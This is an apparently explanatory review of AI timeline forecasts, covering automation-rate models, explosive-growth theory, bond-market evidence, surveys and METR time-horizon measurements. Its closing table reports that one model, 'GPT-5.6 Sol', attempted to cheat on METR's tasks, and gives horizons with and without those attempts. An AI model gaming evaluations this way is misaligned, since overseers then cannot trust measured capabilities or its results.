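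In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in effective compute that levels off slightly above 100 percent, by default at 105 percent. A share above 100 percent has no meaning in itself, but the higher ceiling lets the curve reach 100 percent at a finite level of effective compute. At that level, an otherwise identical curve with a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would be at 95 percent, and it would never reach 100 percent. AI Futures Project argues, plausibly, that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks, but the extra 5 percent determines when it can do the last of them, much as Jones and Tonetti's three assumed endings determine whether growth explodes.

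The first version of the model placed the milestone on the curve using "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, based on how long people take to do them. The forecasters then had to decide whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as much effective compute as the last, or less. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing this one parameter, out of 33, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

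A simple example in calendar time shows how much the parameter matters. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the time horizon is about 1,000 times as long after 40 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the time horizon is infinite after 40 months. After the first year, however, it has grown 8-fold in the first case and about 10-fold in the second. Measurements of current systems are not exact enough to reliably tell the two cases apart.

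The forecasts have changed quickly, and not only in response to new evidence. When AI Futures Project introduced the model in December 2025, its date for full coding automation was three to five years later than in the group's previous model, mainly because the group had changed the equations for how AI speeds up AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

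The next update, in mid-2026, reduced the dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on a general index of capabilities. The other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

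If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give 44 months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 would add less than four months. The simple uplift model is therefore much less sensitive to its assumptions than the time-horizon method. Its weakest input is the five-month doubling time, which relies heavily on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity.

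All three methods give similar dates, and AI Futures Project takes some encouragement from this. The agreement is less convincing because the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three methods, which also share the same forecasts of computing power and labour. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. One forecaster considered the model overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

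AI Futures Project has also become less sure about effective compute. Saying that a new algorithm makes AI three times as efficient requires a measure of equal capability, and the result depends on the measure. An algorithm might save much computation in mathematics but very little in writing. The group now calls the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website shows an index of test results by default instead. The model still uses effective compute internally, so its dates depend on a quantity with no agreed unit.

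### An automation rate that rises and levels off

Kwa built his own model from the same ideas but cut the number of parameters to eight. It covers only the tasks involved in developing AI, and β in this model is the share of those tasks that AI can do. If E is effective compute and H is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, then

β = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

The exponent v, which Kwa calls the automation velocity, determines how much a given increase in effective compute raises automation. As effective compute grows, automation follows an S-curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

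The automation rate x follows directly. Let g be the yearly growth of the natural logarithm of effective compute. The automated share then rises by v × g × β × (1 − β) a year. Dividing by the share of tasks that people still do, which is 1 − β, gives

x = v × g × β

At first x is low because β is low. As β approaches one, x rises and levels off at v × g. The model therefore ends with the constant automation rate that growth theorists assume.

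Kwa assumes that in early 2026 algorithms are improving fivefold a year and computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year. Together they raise effective compute 13-fold a year, so g is about 2.6. He uses a range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v and a range of 25 to 50 percent for β in January 2026. The path below uses the middle of each range and assumes constant growth.

| Start of year | Automated share of AI research tasks | Share of the remaining tasks that AI takes over during the year |
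|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 35% |
| 2027 | 60% | 47% |
| 2028 | 78% | 53% |
| 2029 | 90% | 57% |
| 2030 | 96% | 58% |
| 2031 | 98% | 59% |

On this simplified path, AI reaches 99 percent in September 2031. In Kwa's full simulations, computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and better algorithms become harder to find, but automation speeds up research. The median date for 99 percent in these simulations is late 2032.

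This date depends mostly on extrapolating the growth of chips and algorithms, and less on the automation of AI research. Kwa assumes that automated tasks cannot substitute at all for the tasks people still do, which corresponds to a σ of zero. At 99 percent automation, the same researchers therefore get through 100 times as much work. But experiments also need computing power, and Kwa's parameters imply that a hundredfold increase in research labour raises research output only 1.6-fold to 5-fold.

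#### Sixty percent a year

For the automated share of AI research tasks to rise from 25–50 percent in January 2026 to 99 percent in late 2032, the human share has to shrink at an average continuously compounded rate of about 60 percent a year. Because the human share falls throughout the year, AI would take over 43 to 47 percent of the tasks left at the start of each year. Jones and Tonetti's figures for the past are 1.7 percent for US private business and 4.2 percent for electronics manufacturing.

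These rates describe different things. AI research is a small, almost entirely digital field whose workers build the technology and can use it as soon as it is ready. If it made up 0.1 percent of all tasks in the economy, automating all of it would raise the economy's β by 0.1 percentage points. Kwa's model also has no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and AI companies using it for that task, whereas Jones and Tonetti count work that machines actually took over on farms and in shops and factories. Someone also had to pay for those machines, which is the reason for the 9 percent speed limit in Korinek and Suh's model, while an AI company can give its software another research task without building a factory.

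A better comparison uses the tail of the distribution of task difficulty. Near the top, Kwa's curve has the same shape as Korinek and Suh's Pareto distribution, with v in place of their λ. The middle of Kwa's range gives a v of 0.35, while a λ of about 0.03 fits Moore's law and an automation rate of 1 percent a year. Ten times as much effective compute automates 55 percent of the remaining tasks with the first value and 6 percent with the second. AI research quite possibly has a much thinner tail of difficult tasks than the economy as a whole, but nobody has measured either tail.

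#### Where the parameters come from

The METR note describes its parameters as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". The two that matter most are the velocity, v, and how quickly better algorithms become harder to find. To take β from 38 to 99 percent, effective compute has to grow about 2,100-fold if 1/v is 1.5, and two billion-fold if 1/v is 4.2. At 13-fold growth a year, the first takes three years and the second more than eight.

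Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. This holds up well within his ranges, since a later date requires both slow automation and rapidly diminishing returns. But the ranges come from a fairly small community of forecasters who read one another's work, and it isn't feasible to check the model against the past because AI automated so little AI research before 2025. Later evidence at least doesn't contradict the starting point. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. In his model, this means that AI does more than half of their tasks, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

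The input for computing power is better supported. Kwa describes growth of 2.6-fold a year as consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates. As of its mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project had not revised its own forecasts of computing power since December 2025, and one of its forecasters now expects more investment than the project assumed in them.

The pace of algorithmic progress is much less certain. If algorithms improved threefold a year instead of fivefold, the simplified path would take 17 months longer to reach 99 percent. Kwa says the two main uncertainties behind timelines are how to measure this pace and how gains in effective compute translate into the automation of real tasks.

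### When better AI speeds up AI research

Kwa intends his model to forecast when superhuman AI researchers will arrive, not how fast AI will improve once they are building their own successors. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study that later stage in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They divide research into sectors, such as software and hardware, and include a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one sector can raise research productivity in the others. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

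An example with invented numbers shows how two sectors can explode together when neither would alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software makes possible research that improves software by another 0.8 percent and chips by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to further gains of 0.5 percent in software and 0.3 percent in chips. Each sector's feedback on itself would die away, because 0.8 and 0.3 are both below one. When the sectors are linked, however, the gains eventually grow by about 1 percent from one round to the next, and progress accelerates without limit. Estimating only the feedback within software could therefore miss an explosion.

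Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation fit to trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated. Once this automation is in place, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Converting this into a calendar date requires a forecast of when AI research will be automated, such as Kwa's. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so this result too depends on an assumption about the speed of automation.

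#### More copies or better researchers

AI can improve by running more automated researchers on the same chips, or by becoming able to do research tasks it could not do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises standard models for assuming that the first kind of improvement can replace the second. Taken literally, these models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

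The paper instead applies the model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research, with computing power as capital. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. If σ is low, raising efficiency alone soon adds little, because the tasks AI cannot do hold back progress. This is a good reason to be cautious about effective compute, which combines efficiency and capability. A tenfold cut in the computing power needed to run an AI can count the same as a tenfold larger training run, although only the larger training run is likely to produce a system that can do something new.

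#### The length of a development cycle

The speed of a feedback loop depends on the length of each cycle as well as the strength of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the strength of feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above one and shrink if it is below one. When AI does a lot of research very quickly, cycle length becomes the main limit on how fast gains grow. For example, if each cycle's gain is 20 percent larger than the last, gains double in size in 23 months with six-month cycles and in about four months with one-month cycles.

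Improvements that spread between companies can also make progress self-amplifying across the whole field, even if it would not be within any single company. A forecast based on one leading company, such as AI Futures Project's, could therefore underestimate the feedback. The group's mid-2026 model, however, lowered the estimated chance of extremely fast progress by including the fact that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms.

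### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

Most models of self-improvement assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. Two identical factories produce twice as much as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do these at the same time and combine the results.

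Trammell's example is an effort to make a robot factory more productive. Even if every engineer alive worked on it, the factory's productivity would not double within ten minutes, because engineers have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. A good simulation of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools allow people and machines to use at the same time.

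Suppose ideas become harder to find, so that steady progress requires twice as many researchers each time technology doubles, but each doubling also makes it possible to run four times as many AI researchers. In the usual models, progress then accelerates without limit. In Trammell's analysis, the outcome depends on how many of these researchers can work usefully at the same time. If that number also rises fourfold with each doubling of technology, the usual result holds. If it rises threefold, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly. If it only doubles, progress may become faster than today but does not keep accelerating.

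AI research has at least two limits of this kind. Many steps in a training run or an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish, even with more chips. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experimental records instantly, but they tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

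Trammell argues convincingly that research can't be parallelized without limit, but his argument doesn't show that the limit is close. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, and he still expects automating research to produce a technological explosion. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent instead of more numerous. To find the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones start to duplicate work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

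A limit on parallel work would affect some forecasts much more than others. Kwa's date for 99 percent automation depends mostly on the growth of chips and algorithms, and extra research labour already adds little in his model, so the limit would probably delay that date only slightly. The six-year path of Davidson and colleagues starts once software research is fully automated, when the number of AI researchers could grow fastest. Trammell reports that models of technological development have so far left out parallelisation technology, so six years may be too short even if every other assumption in the simulation is right.

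## Timing inferred from growth statistics, asset prices and forecasters

Nobody has yet made the measurements needed to better estimate task difficulty or how many AI researchers can work at once. Some researchers instead look for evidence about AI timelines in existing data: the long record of world output, national accounts, bond prices and forecasters' opinions. National accounts show faster growth only after it has begun, while bond prices and forecasts could in principle change decades earlier.

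### Extrapolating 12,000 years of growth

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a model to estimates of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, since 10,000 BCE. Output rose from about $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), and the larger the world economy became, the faster it tended to grow. Roodman's figures imply a simple curve:

yearly growth rate ≈ 1.79 / (years left until 2047)

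On this curve, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. It is about 5 percent a year in 2007, 9 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2037, and output becomes infinite in 2047.

Roodman also built a version with random shocks, to allow for events such as the Black Death. In simulations that start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is again 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. Under this model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. That figure is far too confident, and Roodman notes that the calculation leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

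In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population in the same way and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved.

The last two centuries fit the curve badly. Roodman checked each observation against a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulated paths, and since 1990 it has been unusually low. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the curve predicts a 2.5-fold rise. Growth at the technological frontier has been steady for about 150 years, even though some of that period's inventions automated parts of research, as Charles Jones notes in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes.

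The date of infinite output is very sensitive to the starting growth rate. The curve puts growth in 2019 at 6.6 percent, which gives a date of 2047. Actual growth has averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. Starting from that rate, and still assuming that growth doubles with every 3.5-fold rise in output, moves the date to about 2068. Starting from 2 percent, the long-run US rate per person, moves it to about 2109.

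There is also reason to doubt the rule itself, because it relies largely on the loop between output and population that Davidson describes, which broke around 1880. If AI workers restored the loop, the curve might describe growth from then on, but someone would still have to forecast when they will restore it.

Roodman reads the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast for 2047, because in another of his simulations growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse. His later paper, Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median of 2047 and presents it as a challenge to the common view that growth will settle at 2.5 percent or less, which seems the right use for it. If growth did follow such a curve, it would pass 5 percent about 37 years before becoming infinite,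 so ordinary statistics would give decades of warning, but an acceleration caused by AI could skip that gradual phase.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what national statistics should look like if growth were heading towards 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity. In his model, "information capital" such as computers and software can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above one. As it improves, it takes a rising share of income, and because the economy can produce more of it, growth accelerates. In one simulation, with information capital improving by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years and passes 20 percent when the capital share reaches about 80 percent.

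Nordhaus then applied six tests to US data that end around 2015.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital share rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, reaching 80% around 2100 |
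| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though computer equipment's share fell in the latest period | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains | No broad acceleration | Negative |

He also checked consumer spending for signs of accelerating economic growth. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods that were becoming cheaper, the fastest-improving industries would gradually dominate the economy. Across 89 spending categories since 1929, the share spent on such goods has tended to fall slightly, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

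Newer figures give little reason to change this conclusion. Jones and Tonetti's capital share for private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. A straight line through those two points reaches 80 percent around 2120, although their measure is not identical to Nordhaus's. Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) wrote in October that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. By his figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Revenue of that size can grow very fast without showing up clearly in national output.

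The tests are better at describing the present than at predicting when a singularity would occur. Nordhaus extends the capital share in a straight line, even though he is testing the hypothesis that such trends accelerate. The signs he looks for also depend on his model. In the task models, explosive growth comes from machines taking over more tasks and does not require an elasticity of substitution above one. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline case, the capital share stays a little above a third even if growth eventually explodes, so a test that waits for it to reach 80 percent would miss the explosion.

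Productivity growth is a more reliable sign because every theory of an AI-driven acceleration predicts that it will rise, but the sign comes late. If annual TFP growth had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and AI raised the average by one point, statisticians would need about nine years of data before the rise was twice its standard error. A jump of ten points would be obvious in the first year, but it would give little warning because the acceleration would already have begun.

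### What expected growth should do to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that bond markets should react long before national accounts do. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. The standard equation behind the argument is

r = ρ + p + γ × g

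where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The last parameter, γ, describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is one, someone twice as rich values it half as much.

With ρ at 1 percent, γ at one, growth of 2 percent and no risk of catastrophe, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 10 percent after ten years, average growth over 30 years would be 7.3 percent and a 30-year bond would have to yield 8.3 percent. The table covers cases where investors are less certain, with a separate column for a catastrophe within the 30 years.

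| Probability investors assign to the event | 30-year real yield if the event is 10 percent growth after ten years | 30-year real yield if the event is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 8.3% | No price would be low enough |

The yield rises slowly at first as the probability of a growth acceleration increases, because bond prices depend mostly on the scenarios in which investors still need the money. A one-in-five chance of a very large acceleration adds only 0.6 percentage points to the yield, and ordinary news about inflation or government debt can move yields that much.

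When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Their explanation was that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. The table suggests a milder reading, in which low rates are good evidence that investors were not confident of an early acceleration but are compatible with investors giving it a 10 or 20 percent chance.

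Applying the equation also requires evidence that interest rates follow expected growth. Chow and colleagues find that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where people expect faster growth and in countries where growth later turns out to be faster. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship. None of these countries expected growth anywhere near 10 or 30 percent, so the evidence covers much smaller differences in expected growth than the argument concerns.

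Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that growth can take different forms. If AI mainly makes new things possible, such as treatments that add 20 healthy years to a life, people might want to save more today to afford them, even though they expect to be richer.

### Bond yields when new models appear

The level of interest rates reflects everything investors care about, so it is hard to isolate their beliefs about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead study how government bond yields change around the release of major AI models. The current version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds over shares because a company's share price can rise simply on expectations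 that it will make more money.

Bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and persisted six weeks after the release. Part of it came before the release date, possibly because outside experts often see models early. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

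To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates in the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, declines this large would be unusual by chance (p = 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). With a 30-day window, the p-value was 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standards.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around releases in the first group. That makes a coincidence less likely, although one might also expect yields to have risen around the second group, and they did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were good news about AI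 on other questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040.

Taken literally, the equation implies that a fall in yields reflects either lower expected growth or a lower probability of an extreme outcome, meaning human extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. With γ at two, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. It is odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, whenever AI improves faster than expected.

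The estimates look even odder when added up over the 30 releases, because they imply a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in expected growth and 3 percentage points in yields. Long-term Treasury yields rose between the first release and the last, so either other news more than offset the effect, or part of it was temporary or not caused by AI. The releases are also close together. Sixteen of the 30 fall in 2025, and every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of a release. The regression is meant to separate the overlapping effects, but 2025 has no period without a nearby release to use for comparison.

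#### Who trades and who gains

The equation describes an economy in which everyone shares in growth. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares in AI companies, the people who buy government bonds may expect to become poorer. In the example above, bond buyers who expected their own consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year would accept a real interest rate of zero, however fast the economy was growing. The rate would stay that low only if shareholders didn't borrow enough against their future gains to push it back up.

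Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), interest rates instead rise well before any breakthrough, as households compete for wealth that will give them a strategic advantage once transformative AI arrives.

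Others explain the fall in yields through saving or public finances. Wealthy households save much of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they may buy more safe bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question the pessimistic reading of the evidence. They argue that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer and lets it borrow at lower interest rates.

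Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rise around the release of open models, which anyone can download. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if open models spread the gains from AI more widely, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations, and there have been few major open releases.

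If short timelines can either raise or lower yields, economists cannot infer from yields alone when investors expect AI to arrive. Bond markets could still provide the earliest warning of any indicator discussed here, possibly decades before growth accelerates, but economists would first have to agree on which changes in those markets count as a warning. Looking at the prices of shares, bonds and options together would narrow the possibilities. For instance, a safe rate near zero alongside an unusually high expected return on shares would fit Maresca's later model but not the simple equation.

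### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys avoid the problem of interpreting asset prices. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and the private sector are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The median respondent therefore expected AI to add less than a percentage point to growth.

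A growth forecast that accounts for AI combines a belief about what AI will be able to do with a belief about how that would affect the economy. Suppose growth would be 2 percent without rapid AI progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and expects 4 percent growth in that case, should forecast 2.4 percent overall. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the forecast to 2.8 percent. Keeping the chance at 20 percent but expecting 12 percent growth if progress is rapid raises it to 4 percent.

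The disagreement that Karger and colleagues found stems more from beliefs about AI's economic effects than from beliefs about its capabilities, so better capability tests would resolve less of it than one might hope.

Published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected 14 estimates from the previous three years, ranging from 0.07 percentage points a year, in a paper by Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points in Epoch AI's GATE model. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model 0.15. The highest figures come from scenarios and default settings, and their authors do not necessarily believe them. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he personally did not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

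Some of these estimates include checkable dates. The Penn Wharton model puts the largest contribution to growth, 0.2 points, in 2032. Goldman Sachs notes that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthroughs behind them, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a boom would begin in the early 2040s. But national statistics could not confirm the smaller estimates. If growth fluctuates from year to year as much as it has in the past, a boost of 1.5 points would stand out after about four years, while Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 1,800 years.

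### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts are more useful when they come from people who have been right before. Todd scored forecasts from about the last 18 months, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

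| What forecasters were predicting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
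| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

AI beat Todd's forecasts on the two capability tests by a wide margin, although he was more optimistic than most. Forecasts of use and revenue were too low by much less, and the expectation that the wider economy would change little was correct. Moving every AI timeline earlier because of these results would therefore shift the growth date too far.

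The record covers only 18 months, and the questions are closely related. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would have made anyone's forecasts too slow on most of the capability questions. The correct GDP forecast is also weak evidence of skill, because predicting no large change within 18 months has been safe for almost any technology.

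Surveys can give decades of warning if respondents are right about the trend, but very little if they are wrong. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

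## Which tasks AI is able to do

Forecasts can miss by as much as 28 years, which is a good reason to measure what AI can do now instead of asking people what they expect. Researchers either rate a list of tasks by how much AI could help with each one, or give AI the tasks and grade the results. Both approaches concern when AI becomes able to do a task, not when people start using it for that task.

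### Exposure ratings and Acemoglu's estimate

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known ratings in 2023. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 rated a task as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. About 15 percent of US work tasks were exposed to language models alone, and about half were exposed to language models combined with other software.

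These ratings are opinions about what AI could do, since raters don't have to test AI on the task. AI also can't necessarily take over an exposed task. For example, it may only help a lawyer draft a contract in half the time. The ratings have no dates, so calculating an automation rate (x) from them requires further assumptions.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) adds those assumptions. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of a task raises TFP by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of all costs. If checking invoices makes up 1 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. For changes this small, the elasticity of substitution (σ) hardly matters.

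| Step in the calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | about 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Average cost saving on an affected task | about 14% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years (4.6% × 14%) | 0.66% |

About 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI could be profitably automated within ten years. This estimate comes from an MIT study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building a vision system with the wages it would save. AI would cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 14 percent on average. That figure is based on early experiments in which AI tools saved about 27 percent of labour costs, and it is lower because labour is only part of what a task costs. On these estimates, GDP would rise by about 1 percent over the decade, according to MIT Sloan.

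Acemoglu's calculation implies an automation rate, although he doesn't present it as one. If AI took over 4.6 percent of the tasks that people do within ten years, x would be 0.47 percent a year, little more than a quarter of the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti measure for all machines since 1950. Acemoglu is in effect treating AI as a fairly ordinary invention, though the rate isn't absurdly low for a single technology, since other machines would keep taking over tasks too.

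*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu thinks the true figure is probably lower because the early experiments on AI's productivity effects covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success, so AI has less to learn from.

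Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in 2024 by putting other published estimates into his formula. Their estimates of extra TFP growth ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, ten times Acemoglu's figure. AI would add 0.68 points, for example, if half of all tasks were exposed to it, half of those were worth automating, and their costs fell by 27 percent. AI would then take over a quarter of people's tasks in ten years, an automation rate of 2.8 percent a year. The formula can't be used to determine whether this rate or the 0.47 percent implied by Acemoglu's estimates is closer to the truth.

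AI progress has made most of Acemoglu's inputs out of date. The raters in 2023 judged systems that mainly answered questions in text, but current systems also produce animations, floor plans and 3D models. The vision study estimated the cost of systems that a firm had to build for one purpose, whereas a general-purpose model spreads its development cost over many tasks. The cost-savings figure came from chatbots that assisted workers, but experienced workers now judge that more than half of AI's answers to typical text-based tasks need no editing. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better.

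### Time horizons

METR's time horizons come from tests instead of ratings. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50 percent chance of success. This length refers to the person's working time, which is usually several times longer than the AI's.

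The tasks METR uses to test AI are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and runs each AI six times on every task.

| System | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
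|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

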